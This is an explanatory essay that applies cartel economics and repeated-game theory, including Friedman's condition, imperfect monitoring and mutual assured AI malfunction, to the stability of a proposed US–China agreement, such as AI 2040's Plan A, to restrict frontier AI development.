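# Cartel theory and the stability of a US–China agreement to restrict frontier AI

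## The proposed arrangement and the economics it borrows

Frontier AI means the most capable AI systems that exist, or that someone could build, at a given time. The United States and China are the two leading builders, and several groups have proposed that their governments agree to restrict development. The proposals respond to fear of a race to superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, in which each government hurries because the other does and neither leaves time to make the systems safe. Restraint by the two leaders would achieve little, however, if a third country could build what they had given up.

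Under the proposed arrangement, the United States and China would promise to restrain their own frontier AI and to exclude everyone else from it. This two-member club resembles a cartel, a group of producers that agree to limit competition among themselves with no court to enforce the agreement. Economists have spent decades working out when cartels hold.

Either promise can fail while the other holds. Both members could comply fully while a well-funded program elsewhere overtakes them, or one member could train a forbidden system in a hidden data centre while every outsider is years behind. The two failures also need different remedies, because inspectors in Chinese and American data centres cannot stop a laboratory in a third country, and export controls on chips do not affect the chips a member already owns.

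### Plan A

The most detailed proposal of this kind is Plan A, which the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, published in *AI 2040* in July 2026. The group wrote it as a year-by-year story and offers it as a recommendation, not a prediction. They put the chance that Plan A or something like it happens at 5 to 20 percent.

In the timetable summarized in *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), the two countries agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, pause frontier development in 2035 at the level of top human experts, and restart it in 2040. In the group's story, superintelligence arrives in 2030 without the deal. The group also considered a complete shutdown but decided against recommending it because they expected it to be unstable and hard to win support for, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*.

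Plan A restricts AI by controlling chips. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan's text, describes the steps in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Only a few companies design AI chips and only a few factories can make them, so the two governments take joint control of new supply. They then trace existing chips through sales records and the electricity use of large data centres, and move them into licensed sites that the other side may audit. The group estimates that this would find 98.5 percent of existing chips. Between 2029 and the pause, the two countries raise a shared ceiling on AI capability.

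Accounts of the plan differ slightly on the role of third countries. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that its main recommendation is a deal between "all major world powers". Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, told the podcast 80,000 Hours, in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, that the deal starts with two countries but "can't really stay that way", because other countries will also build AI and own large parts of the chip supply chain. In the story, the two governments consult others from the start, and within a year or two most major countries belong to a body called the Consortium, though not all at the same level. Kokotajlo conceded that the group had been vague about how much power each would hold. Alexander describes the other countries as close to observers, which follow the rules and in return get data centres on their territory, access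 to the AI systems and a share of the wealth. He calls this a nice gesture but not strictly necessary, since no other country can do much with AI.

If Alexander is right, the members lose almost nothing by excluding other countries. The *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) gives some reason to doubt Alexander's view. It argues that mid-sized economies could probably produce frontier models within a few years by pooling the computing power they have, plan or could soon obtain. Its main reservation is that keeping up with a moving frontier would take much more investment, but this mostly doesn't apply during a pause, because the frontier stops moving.

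Plan A also deliberately makes entry easier. Its second principle is total research transparency, under which developers publish how they train their systems, and its third is to let other companies and countries catch up. Outsiders may reach the ceiling but not pass it, so Plan A is a looser club than the strict version and relies on chip control to enforce the limit. Alexander acknowledges that chip control will weaken with time. Systems that need a city-sized data centre today may later need only a university's equipment, and then almost anyone could be hiding a project.

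It is unclear how the enlarged club would settle disputes. Under Plan A, the Consortium would ban any training practice that most nations, "weighted by bargaining clout", consider unsafe. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that this is not a procedure and leaves the two leaders to bargain and threaten as before. Someone on the plan's side replied that even this much structure is better than no deal, and that the group would gladly adopt a better design.

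Other drafts take a harder line with outsiders. The treaty text that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* lets members make and own chips under monitoring. Countries that stay out risk a "protective response" from other states, and the book's *Article VI AI Chip Production Monitoring* adds that members could also cut them off from rented computing power and AI models.

### Why economists expect cartels to break

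A hypothetical market shows the difficulty. Two firms sell bottled water that costs nothing to produce, and the price in dollars is 120 minus the total number of bottles sold. They agree to sell 30 bottles each, so the price is $60 and each firm earns $1,800. If one firm secretly sells 40, the price falls to $50, and that firm earns $2,000 while its partner earns $1,500. If both sell 40, the price falls to $40 and each earns $1,600, less than if both had kept the agreement.

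A cartel agreement raises the price, and the higher price tempts each member to make extra sales. Members can't prevent this with a contract, as ordinary businesses would, because most countries outlaw price-fixing and no judge will order a firm to honour the agreement. They rely instead on the threat that a partner who discovers cheating will stop restraining itself too, starting a price war. The threat deters cheating only if the partner can detect it, which may be hard when the partner sees only a lower price that weak demand could also explain.

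The high price also attracts outsiders. Suppose the two firms keep their word, but a third opens a spring and sells 30 bottles. The price drops to $30, and each of the original firms earns $900, half as much as before.

Some cartels last for years, but cartel theory predicts that they need something more than the agreement itself to hold them together.

### From markets to AI

The parts of a cartel correspond fairly well to the parts of a two-member club.

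| Cartel | Two-member club |
|---|---|
| Output that each firm agrees to limit | Capability that each country agrees not to exceed |
| Profit from the higher price | Lower risk of catastrophe, plus a share of control over what AI makes possible |
| Secret extra sales | Breakout: a secret advance past the agreed limit |
| Price war | Renewed racing |
| Entrants drawn by the high price | Fast followers: outside countries or firms that can reach the restrained frontier soon after the members |

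Just as firms in a cartel argue about market shares, the United States and China would argue about who keeps the lead. Plan A gives China access to algorithms and time to catch up. These terms are the most likely to attract Beijing, but Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that they are also the most likely to make the deal unacceptable in Washington. A deal that locked in an American advantage would instead be hard for Beijing to accept.

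The comparison is weaker in other places, and the differences do not all point the same way.

States can use force against a partner that cheats, which no firm can lawfully do. Under Plan A, each member could destroy the computing power that the other had built since the deal, either through kill switches or because the new data centres stand in third countries (Kokotajlo's examples are American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada). This makes punishment much faster and heavier than a price war, and the same power could help to keep outsiders out. The same critic pointed out a new danger, that a government might use this power for reasons unrelated to AI safety, for instance because its own economy depended less on chips. Evidence of a dangerous AI project might also be less clear than missiles on radar, because it could come from a panel of experts who disagree.

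Renewed racing is also worse than a price war. After a price war, firms can usually go back to roughly where they were. A race that resumes after several years of restraint starts with far more computing power than the original, perhaps ten or a hundred times as much by Kokotajlo's estimate, and so runs faster. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* argues that this could leave the world worse off than no deal, especially if the original race would have been slow and fairly safe. A reviewer in *Plan A by AI 2040* was less sure, since safety researchers would have used the intervening years and the risk may depend more on what they had learned than on speed. Either way, the country that resumes racing as punishment suffers much of the harm itself.

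Entry also harms an AI agreement differently than it harms a cartel. A small new seller takes only a small share of a cartel's profit, but a single outside program that passes the ceiling could cause the catastrophe the members held back to avoid, however small its share of the world's AI.

The most serious weakness is that a lead in AI may be permanent. A firm that cheats on a cartel gains for a few months and then earns less for years because prices fall, and the prospect of that loss deters cheating. But if one breakout can settle for good who controls AI, no later rounds remain in which to punish it, and the members are in effect playing the game once.

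### The game played once

Economists analyse a single round of this kind as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by cheating whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither cheated. It has four payoffs. T is what a member gets from cheating alone, C from mutual restraint, R from mutual racing, and S from restraint while the other cheats. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > C > R > S. Gan, who built a formal model of an AI pause, uses these illustrative values:

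| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States restrains** | US 2.5, China 2.5 | US 0.6, China 3.2 |
| **United States races** | US 3.2, China 0.6 | US 1.0, China 1.0 |

The payoffs assume that each country values survival at 1 and full control over AI at 4. Each expects half the control, worth 2, unless one country races alone and takes all of it. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if neither races, 20 percent if one does and 40 percent if both do. Racing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and restraint subtracts 0.2. Mutual restraint is then worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 to each country, racing alone 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2, mutual racing 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0, and restraint while the other races 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6. Gan says no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control, so the table is useful for ranking the outcomes but does not measure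 their value.

If China restrains, the United States gets 3.2 from racing and 2.5 from restraint. If China races, the United States gets 1.0 from racing and 0.6 from restraint. Racing is therefore better for the United States whatever China does. China faces the same numbers, so both race and get 1.0 each, when mutual restraint would have given them 2.5 each. Signing an agreement would not change this, even if both leaders sincerely preferred mutual restraint, because each side would still gain 0.7 by breaking the agreement while the other kept it.

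The result depends on how dangerous a lone breakout is. If nothing else changes, once the chance of catastrophe from one country racing alone exceeds 34 percent, T falls below C and a member that trusts the other to restrain itself has no reason to cheat. Fear of AI could therefore turn the dilemma into a problem of trust, which is easier to solve. It may not have that effect in practice, because frightened governments would probably set the ceiling lower, and slightly exceeding a low ceiling could again look safe enough to be tempting.

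The table also leaves out third countries. Suppose an outside program kept the chance of catastrophe at 40 percent whatever the members did, and took a third of the control, leaving each member a third. Mutual restraint would then be worth 1.2 to each member, and mutual racing 0.6. The gain from cooperating would shrink from 1.5 to 0.6, all of it from saved development costs.

A club therefore faces two threats, cheating by its members and entry by outsiders. A single round gives members no reason to keep the deal, so they need a reason from somewhere else. The threat of entry depends on how soon outsiders could reach the frontier once the members stop advancing it, and on what the members could do about it.

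## Repeated-game theory of when cheating pays

In a single round, a government that cheats faces no later response. But governments usually meet again, and if one cheats this year, the other may stop restraining itself next year. That prospect is more likely to hold the agreement together if both governments care about later years, and if those years will still matter once one of them has cheated.

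### Friedman's condition

The basic result comes from James Friedman's *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames* (1971). A supergame is a game made up of many rounds of a smaller one. Friedman let players care less about the future than about the present, while most theorists of the time left discounting out, as Fudenberg and Maskin later noted. The discount factor, δ, is the weight between 0 and 1 that a player gives to the next round relative to this one. If δ is 0.9, a payoff of 1 in every round from now on is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ..., which adds up to 1/(1 − δ), or 10.

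Suppose each member restrains itself as long as the other always has, and races forever once the other cheats. Economists call this plan a grim trigger. Suppose also that each member sees cheating at once, so that a cheat enjoys only one round before the other responds. Each member then compares two streams of payoffs:

- Keeping the agreement brings C in every round, worth C/(1 − δ).
- Cheating brings T now and R in every later round, worth T + δR/(1 − δ).

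Restraint holds if C/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δR/(1 − δ). Multiplying through by 1 − δ gives C ≥ (1 − δ)T + δR, which rearranges to

δ ≥ (T − C)/(T − R).

With the payoffs used earlier (T = 3.2, C = 2.5, R = 1.0), the threshold is 0.7/2.2, or about 0.32. A member that cheats gains 0.7 once and loses 1.5 in every later round, so it keeps the agreement even if it weights the next round only a third as much as this one. The threshold stays at about 0.32 if we also count the loss of all later rounds in a catastrophe, at the 10, 20 and 40 percent chances assumed earlier.

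The two bottled-water firms need more patience. If one keeps to 30 bottles, the other does best by selling 45, which earns it $2,025, against $1,800 under the agreement and $1,600 in open competition. The threshold is therefore 225/425, or 9/17 (about 0.53). The solutions to MIT OpenCourseWare's *14.15/6.207 Networks Problem Set #9* give the same value for two firms that choose quantities and face a straight-line demand curve. If the firms compete on price instead, a firm that slightly undercuts its partner takes the whole market and doubles its profit for one round, after which competition drives profits to zero. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Application*, a lecture chapter on cartels, gives a threshold of 1/2 for this case. More members would raise it. The AI threshold is lower only because the illustrative payoffs make mutual racing much worse than mutual restraint.

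The discount factor reflects both the players' patience and the chance that the game will continue. If the game might stop, players have less to lose by cheating. *Repeated play and collusion in an N-firm Bertrand oligopoly* (2015) shows that two price-setting firms cannot collude, however patient they are, if their market is more likely than not to disappear after each round. With the AI payoffs, cooperation becomes impossible when the chance of stopping exceeds 68 percent. A president who expects a successor to tear up the treaty faces a milder version of this problem. Slow detection also makes cheating more attractive, because the cheat collects T for longer.

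The threat to race forever may not be credible, since the punisher would also lose 1.5 a round. After one side cheats, both would gain by forgiving it and starting again, and a member that expects forgiveness is less deterred from cheating. Farrell and Maskin (1989) found in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games* that in many games this possibility reduces the cooperation that threats can support. Harsher punishment can support more cooperation. In the MIT problem set, one round of deliberate overproduction before the firms settle into ordinary competition lowers the quantity-setting threshold from 0.53 to 0.39.

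### A prize that ends the game

Friedman's condition assumes that the other member can still punish the cheat in the next round, but a successful breakout might make that impossible. An AI agreement may therefore be harder to keep than the condition implies, even for a government with a discount factor of 0.9, which is far above the threshold.

Suppose that cheating wins a prize W with probability q, which ends the game, and otherwise leads to racing forever. W is the whole value of having won, counted from the next round. Restraint now holds if

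C/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δ[qW + (1 − q)R/(1 − δ)].

With a discount factor δ of 0.9, permanent restraint is worth 25 and permanent racing is worth 10. Cheating is worth 3.2 + 0.9 × [qW + 10(1 − q)], where q is the cheater's chance of winning and W is the value of the prize. The chance of winning needed to make cheating better than restraint falls quickly as the prize grows.

| Value of the prize, W | Cheating pays if the chance of winning exceeds |
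|---|---|
| 25 | 95% |
| 40 | 47% |
| 50 | 36% |
| 100 | 16% |
| 200 | 7% |

Nobody knows the right value of W. The earlier payoffs put survival at 1 and full control over AI at 4, so a winner that received both in every later round, with no further costs or risks, would have a prize worth 50. The rows further down the table would apply to a government that put a much higher value on permanent control, or on denying it to the other side.

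Patience does not solve this problem as it does Friedman's, because a more patient government cares more about both the benefits of lasting restraint and a lasting victory. If the prize is 5 in every later round, cheating becomes worthwhile at a 36 percent chance of winning when the discount factor is 0.9. That threshold rises only toward 37.5 percent as the discount factor approaches 1.

The political scientist James Fearon pointed to the same difficulty in civil wars in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998). A faction that breaks a power-sharing deal may eliminate its opponents or weaken them permanently, and the threat of retaliation then no longer protects the deal. Measures that keep the victim able to respond therefore help an AI agreement more than measures that make the response harsher. The power to shut down a cheater's chips, as in Plan A, would help mainly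 by lowering q.

### Final dates and booms

A known final date also prevents cooperation, however patient the members are. Suppose that 2039, the last full year of Plan A's pause, were also the last year in which the agreement mattered. Neither member would have any later restraint to lose, so both would cheat in 2039. In 2038, both would know that they would cheat the next year whatever they did now, so they would cheat then too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier year, back to the first, so cooperation never starts.

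Fearon gives this result little weight because small changes to the game can remove it, such as making the players unsure which round is the last. The result also applies less well here because the two governments would still have to deal with each other in 2041. A scheduled restart could nonetheless strain the agreement, since a member that expected the race to resume would have reason to prepare a head start in the final months.

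The temptation to cheat can also change with demand. Rotemberg and Saloner (1986), in *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Price Wars during Booms*, studied cartels facing demand that rises and falls. The temptation is greatest during a boom, because a firm that undercuts its partners captures an unusually large market, while its punishment comes later, when demand will probably be back to average. A cartel can respond by lowering its own price during the boom, giving up some profit to reduce the gain from cheating and keep the agreement from collapsing.

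The evidence from industry is mixed. An earlier version, *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms* (1984), cites price wars among railroads in the 1880s and car makers in the 1950s, both in periods of high demand. It also cites cement prices, which tended to fall when the economy grew. *Business Cycles and Oligopoly Supergames* found little sign of price wars in booms or recessions across American manufacturing, though prices moved against the business cycle more in high-margin industries than in others.

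A technical breakthrough could increase the temptation to cheat on an AI agreement, as a boom does in a cartel. With a discount factor of 0.5, a cheat gives up future gains worth 1.5, so a discovery that raised T, the payoff from cheating, from 3.2 to above 4.0 for one round would make cheating worthwhile. With a discount factor of 0.9, T would have to exceed 16. Just as a cartel can cut its price to keep its members in, the US and China could raise the agreement's ceiling on capability, sacrificing some safety to keep both countries in.

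The comparison works only if the surge is temporary. In Rotemberg and Saloner's model, demand in one period is independent of demand in the next. If the stakes in AI rise steadily instead, members have more to lose in later rounds than they can gain by cheating now, which makes restraint easier at first and harder as the largest gain gets closer.

### Why racing remains possible

Even very patient members may not cooperate. Ellison's *Dynamic Competition* shows that, in the standard model of price competition, firms patient enough to sustain perfect collusion could also compete forever. Both outcomes are equilibria, meaning neither side can gain by changing its own plan alone. The same is true in the AI game. Racing is the better reply to a rival that will race in every round, so two members that expect this of each other will both race. Friedman's condition therefore specifies when a club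 could hold once both members expect it to, but not how they would come to expect it.

Extreme danger may change this. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that choose how fast to develop a technology while safety research advances at a steady rate. The further the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, the more likely a disaster that ends both firms' profits. When the danger is low, the firms race. At intermediate levels, both racing and a joint slowdown are equilibria. When the danger is high enough, permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium, because the leader gains from slowing down for a while even if its rival never does. If each firm learns of the other's progress only after a delay, however, racing can again be an equilibrium. With the payoffs used here, and all else equal, restraint becomes the better reply to a racing rival only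 if the chance of catastrophe from mutual racing rises from 40 percent to more than 53 percent.

Fudenberg and Koh model firms, but they think their results might also apply to the United States and China. In a companion model, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), each firm suspects that its rival may be a type that never stops racing. If the suspicion is strong, every equilibrium ends in disaster, even though two rational firms would both prefer to stop. More trust makes stopping possible, and a great deal of trust makes it very unlikely that two rational firms race forever. When the danger is high, a promise that would be worthless in a one-round prisoner's dilemma might therefore help by raising trust.

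### Agreeing on terms

The calculations so far give each country 2.5 from mutual restraint. If the terms instead favour the United States, giving it 3.0 and China 2.0, the American threshold falls to 0.09 and the Chinese threshold rises to 0.55, so the agreement depends on China's patience. Fearon likewise concludes, more generally, that lopsided agreements between equally powerful states are harder to enforce because the side with the worse deal has more reason to break them.

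Equal terms can also fail. A leading member that expected to do well in a race might value mutual racing at 2.0 instead of 1.0. Its threshold on equal terms would then be 0.58, and it might demand a larger share to stay in. Fearon treats the state that suffers less without an agreement as the more powerful one. Sometimes only deals that favour that state are enforceable, and the lagging member may be unwilling to accept them.

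The lagging member may be the harder one to satisfy. In the model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a country accepts a moratorium only if it considers a catastrophe bad enough. The country behind has to fear catastrophe more, because that threshold rises with a country's chance of losing the race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people choose repeatedly between safe development and a faster, unsafe kind that raised their own risk of a setback. Players who had fallen behind tended to choose the unsafe kind more often, but this result came from an exploratory analysis and its statistical strength depended on what else the researchers controlled for. There was firmer evidence that players became more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so.

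Members must agree on terms before they can enforce them. Fearon models this bargaining as a contest of endurance. Two states face two possible deals, and each prefers a different one. Both suffer from having no agreement until one gives in, and then they play a repeated prisoner's dilemma under the deal the other state preferred.

A long future makes that dilemma easier to solve, for the reasons Friedman gave. It also makes each state hold out longer for better terms, because those terms will benefit it for more years and a year's delay matters less. In Fearon's example, the preferred deal is worth 20 percent more than the other one, and the states discount the future by 10 percent a year. In the slowest equilibrium, they take an average of one year to agree. With a 5 percent discount rate, they would take two.

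Fearon finds this pattern in trade talks and in the early Cold War. In the Kennedy Round of tariff negotiations, the main concessions came in May 1967, just before the US government's negotiating authority expired. In 1955 the US secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, argued against giving up bargaining power for little in return, because the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely. A US government that expected its lead in chips to grow would have a similar reason to wait.

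The delay is not inevitable, because Fearon's result depends on there being only two possible deals. When states can offer any compromise between the two, bargaining theory gives no clear prediction. Delay is also shorter when states lose more by going without a deal, and a government that expected superintelligence by 2030 would consider every year of delay a serious loss. Fixed-term agreements should be quicker to reach, since less is at stake in the terms. That is an argument for a five-year pause over a permanent one, although the fixed end date brings back the last-round problem.

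In Fearon's model, states that expect no deal to be enforceable have little reason to negotiate seriously. An absence of serious talks may therefore mean that the states fear cheating, even if neither side says so. If they bargain hard over terms, they probably think they could enforce an agreement.

### One race or many

Whether the threat of future racing can protect an agreement depends largely on whether one country can permanently win the AI competition. The Trump administration's July 2025 action plan was titled "Winning the AI Race", and Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* describes the US government as treating AI as a contest with a single victor. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, traces Washington's strategy to a similar belief, that the first country to build artificial general intelligence will gain a permanent advantage. Both articles dispute this view,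 but if it is right, W is very large.

According to *Counter considerations on AI arms races*, supporters of racing also commonly argue that China would race whatever the United States did, so the United States should race too. This argument does not require the race to have a finish line. It describes the racing equilibrium from the American side, and it would no longer hold if China could credibly show that it would stop when the United States did.

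An article in Lawfare argues that AI competition is a repeated game. Weapons have usually spread quickly to other countries able to build them, and digital technologies are easier to copy, so a temporary lead in AI should bring only small rewards. A 2026 Stanford report quoted by Futurism gives this view some support. It found that American and Chinese models had traded first place in performance rankings several times since early 2025, and that the best American model led by 2.7 percent in March 2026. If leads remain this short, q is probably low and cheating yields little more than T.

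But these rankings compare publicly available models, and a breakout would involve a hidden one. A small lead could also matter much more if AI systems began to speed up their own development. The Lawfare article allows for one way to win such a contest for good, which is to use a temporary lead to disable the rival permanently. Formal models do not settle the matter either. Gan assumes that being overtaken during a pause is a decisive loss, but acknowledges that this does not follow from the physical part of the model.

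An agreement can be unsafe even if the repeated-game view is probably right. Suppose a government thinks a breakout has an 80 percent chance of bringing only a brief lead and a 20 percent chance of bringing permanent control. If it values permanent control at 100, it does better by cheating, because 20 percent exceeds the 16 percent threshold.

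## Theory of hidden cheating, monitoring and punishment

Friedman's condition assumes that each member learns of cheating right after the round in which it happens, but real cartels often have to guess whether anyone has cheated. In *A Theory of Oligopoly*, Stigler (1964) argued that an agreement needs enforcement if its members could profit from breaking it, and that enforcement consists mostly of detecting cheating. Once rivals know about a secret price cut, they match it, and the cut is no longer profitable. A cartel that detects cheating slowly or unreliably has to accept smaller profits, for instance by setting a price not much above the competitive one, so that members gain little by cheating.

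A secret is harder to keep when there are more ways to discover it. If a rival has an independent chance p of hearing about each secret price cut, its chance of hearing about at least one of n cuts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. When p is 1 percent, the rival has a 63 percent chance of finding out if the firm offers cuts to 100 customers, and is almost certain to find out if it offers them to 1,000. A large AI project would be hard to hide for the same reason if each engineer, supplier and building had an independent 1 percent chance of revealing it. The chances are probably not independent, because a government that can silence one engineer can usually silence the others.

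Stigler's calculations suggest that a cartel is easier to sustain with two members than with more, because a cheat gains less before being suspected. In a market with 100 buyers, each with a 95 percent chance of staying with its usual supplier, a firm with one rival can secretly raise its sales by about 3 percent before the rival has reason to suspect cheating. A firm with nine rivals can take about 4 percent from each rival, or 38 percent in all.

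But firms in a cartel can also infer cheating from the customers they lose, because price cuts work by attracting customers. Members of an AI club would lack this evidence, since a government that secretly trains a forbidden system takes no customers from anyone. They would have to monitor chips, electricity and staff instead. This is closer to the method Stigler considered ideal for legal cartels, which is to fix each firm's share, inspect output, and make firms that exceed their quota compensate the rest.

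### How long cheating can stay hidden

Suppose a member discovers cheating only after L rounds. The cheat then collects T for L rounds and R in every later round, and restraint holds if

δ^L ≥ (T − C)/(T − R).

When L is 1, this is Friedman's condition. With the usual payoffs (T = 3.2, C = 2.5, R = 1.0), the right-hand side is 0.32. If the discount factor is 0.9, the left-hand side is 0.35 for a delay of ten rounds and 0.31 for eleven, so the agreement can survive a delay of at most ten. If the discount factor is 0.5, it can survive a delay of only one round.

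The limit of ten rounds, or ten years if a round is a year, assumes that the victim can still race effectively once it discovers the cheating. In AI, the critical factor is the response window, the time in which the other member can still answer a breakout before it becomes decisive. If each hidden round also gives the cheat a 5 percent chance of winning a permanent prize worth 50, the value used earlier for survival and full control, the longest tolerable delay falls from ten rounds to five. With a 10 percent chance per round, it falls to three.

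### Punishing members who did nothing wrong

Detection is often slow because the evidence is ambiguous. *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2010) compares a cartel member to a gambler who suspects a loaded die. Losing 20 rounds out of 50, when the gambler expected to lose 15, proves little, since a gambler would lose at least that many with a fair die about 8 percent of the time. Losing 400 out of 1,000, when the gambler expected to lose 300, leaves almost no doubt. Waiting improves the evidence, but in AI it also leaves less time to respond. A government that cannot wait has to act on evidence that will sometimes be wrong.

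*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models a cartel whose firms cannot see each other's output. They see only the market price, which falls when someone cheats but also when demand is weak. The firms agree on a trigger price, and whenever the market price drops below it, they all return to ordinary competition for a fixed time before colluding again.

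In equilibrium no firm cheats, and every firm knows this, so they know that weak demand set off each price war. They fight it anyway because, if they ignored low prices, each of them could cheat without consequence and the agreement would collapse. Many economists had taken recurring price wars as a sign that firms kept trying to form a cartel and failing. Green and Porter showed that a working cartel could produce the same pattern.

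An AI agreement with imperfect monitoring would have the same problem. Suppose that in each round there is a 5 percent chance of a false alarm when both members comply, and that any alarm starts permanent racing, which is worth 10. The value of restraint, V, then satisfies

V = 2.5 + 0.9 × (0.95V + 0.05 × 10),

which gives 20.3, compared with 25 if there were no false alarms. The agreement would have a 40 percent chance of collapsing within ten rounds although nobody had cheated.

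Whether members keep such an agreement depends on how much more often the alarm sounds when someone cheats. If cheating sets it off half the time, cheating for one round is worth 3.2 + 0.9 × (0.5 × 20.3 + 0.5 × 10), or 16.9, which is less than the 20.3 from restraint, so members keep the agreement. If cheating sets it off only 10 percent of the time, cheating is worth 20.6, and members cheat. Restraint holds only if cheating sets off the alarm at least about 12.5 percent of the time.

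Members can reduce the cost of false alarms by shortening the punishment or by demanding stronger evidence.

| False alarms per round | Chance of detecting cheating per round | Punishment | Value of restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Any above 5% | Permanent racing | 25.0 |
| 5% | 50% | Permanent racing | 20.3 |
| 5% | 50% | Two rounds of racing | 23.8 |
| 1% | 30% | Permanent racing | 23.8 |

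Restraint holds in all four cases. In the third case, two rounds of racing are enough to deter cheating, though one would be too few, and the members recover most of what they had lost to false alarms. But a short punishment works only if the members can stop racing afterwards, and a resumed AI race may be hard to stop. Requiring stronger evidence before punishing avoids that problem, but it leaves a cheat undetected for longer, 3.3 rounds on average instead of 2. If the race offers a decisive prize, the extra delay could matter more than the false alarms.

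*Optimal Cartel Equilibria with Imperfect Monitoring* (1986), by Dilip Abreu, David Pearce and Ennio Stacchetti, describes the best scheme for deterring hidden cheating when all firms are treated alike. The scheme needs only two regimes, the most cooperative one that the firms can sustain and the harshest one that they can credibly threaten. Firms move to the harsh regime only after signals that are much more likely under cheating than under compliance. Adding mild penalties for weak evidence does not improve the scheme. For an AI agreement, this supports requiring strong evidence of cheating and then responding heavily, though diplomats would probably prefer small, graduated sanctions.

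These models also depend on a signal that everyone can see, such as a market price. Evidence of a hidden data centre would more likely come from one side's spies, who may not want to reveal it. The United States could then believe it was punishing a violation while China believed it was suffering an unprovoked breach. A joint inspection body would help even if it detected no more than the two countries' intelligence services, because both governments would be reacting to the same findings.

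### Whether the victim would carry out the threat

Threats that hurt the side making them are hard to believe. Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist writing in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), notes that this is less of a problem when carrying out the threat after an attack is simple self-interest. Racing is likewise in a country's self-interest once its partner is racing, since it brings 1.0 and restraint brings 0.6. The threat is harder to believe a little later, when both sides would be tempted to forgive and start again.

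Farrell and Maskin's work on renegotiation suggests solving this by choosing a punishment that the victim would not want to cut short. After cheating, the cheat could restrain itself for one round while the other member advances alone. The victim gets 3.2 instead of 2.5, so it has no reason to forgive early. The cheat gets 0.6 and then returns to the agreement, for a total of 23.1. If it refused and raced, it would get 1.0 and still face the same punishment a round later, for a total of 21.8, so it does better to accept. The punishment deters cheating whenever the discount factor is at least 0.37, only a little above Friedman's threshold.

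In practice the guilty country would be shutting down data centres while its rival trained systems past the ceiling. On the earlier assumptions, that doubles the round's chance of catastrophe from 10 to 20 percent. If leading alone for one round could win the prize, the guilty country would probably refuse and race. Compensation seems safer. A member that exceeded its limit could hand over computing power, much as the legal cartels Stigler described made firms pay for exceeding their quotas. This also penalises the cheat and benefits the victim, and it need not push anyone past the ceiling. An innocent member would resent giving up computing power after a false alarm, but it would lose far less than in a permanent race.

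### Sabotage instead of racing

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), under which a state that makes a bid for AI dominance can expect rivals to sabotage its project. This lets the victim respond without racing. The sabotage could range from covert tampering to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, physical strikes on data centres. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* argues that rivals have a motive to interfere whether or not a state could control the superintelligence it built. A state that kept control could undermine its rivals' security, and a state that lost control could endanger everyone.

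The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side can destroy the other even after being attacked. Wildeford disputes the parallel in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, and with a co-author has argued that MAIM lacks the reliable retaliation and clear attribution of nuclear deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that MAIM needs neither, because it aims to stop a project before it succeeds. They compare it to American efforts against Iran's nuclear programme. Sabotage lowers q, the cheat's chance of winning the prize, while racing after the cheating has occurred may not.

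Other critics doubt that states could observe their rivals well enough to use sabotage effectively. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliably observing a rival's progress is harder than the proposal suggests. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* adds that the red lines are unclear and that nobody could monitor them. Hendrycks and Khoja propose one red line, which is fully autonomous AI research, where AI systems design their successors. David Abecassis objected that this process might reach superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections say it would take months or years, and that if those projections are wrong, better monitoring would let states set an earlier red line.

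They also say that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. That is a fair defence of MAIM if the alternative is an unrestrained race. It helps less when both sides are keeping an agreement, because a false alarm would lead one member to attack a compliant partner.

It is also unclear how much sabotage would deter cheating. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND argued that a country which halts its own programme loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged, so the threat gives it little reason to halt. With the payoffs used here, if sabotage ended each violation after one round and the agreement then resumed, cheating would be worth 3.2 + 0.9 × 25, or 25.7, slightly more than the 25 from restraint. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a country determined to race would also have to pay for defences and face further escalation, and that MAIM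 can slow such a country even if it doesn't deter it. A club would probably need to add a penalty beyond sabotage, such as compensation in computing power.

The threat of sabotage might not last, either. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) concludes that a regime based on this threat is stable only if each side has enough visibility and enough ability to sabotage. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), better surveillance and stronger defences could make covert sabotage infeasible, leaving only the threat of missile attack, which would be dangerously unstable. Covert sabotage also tempts members of a club to cheat in a hidden way. A member could damage an honest partner's permitted projects to get ahead, and Mueller observes that a country that expects its attack to stay secret is hard to deter with threats of retaliation.

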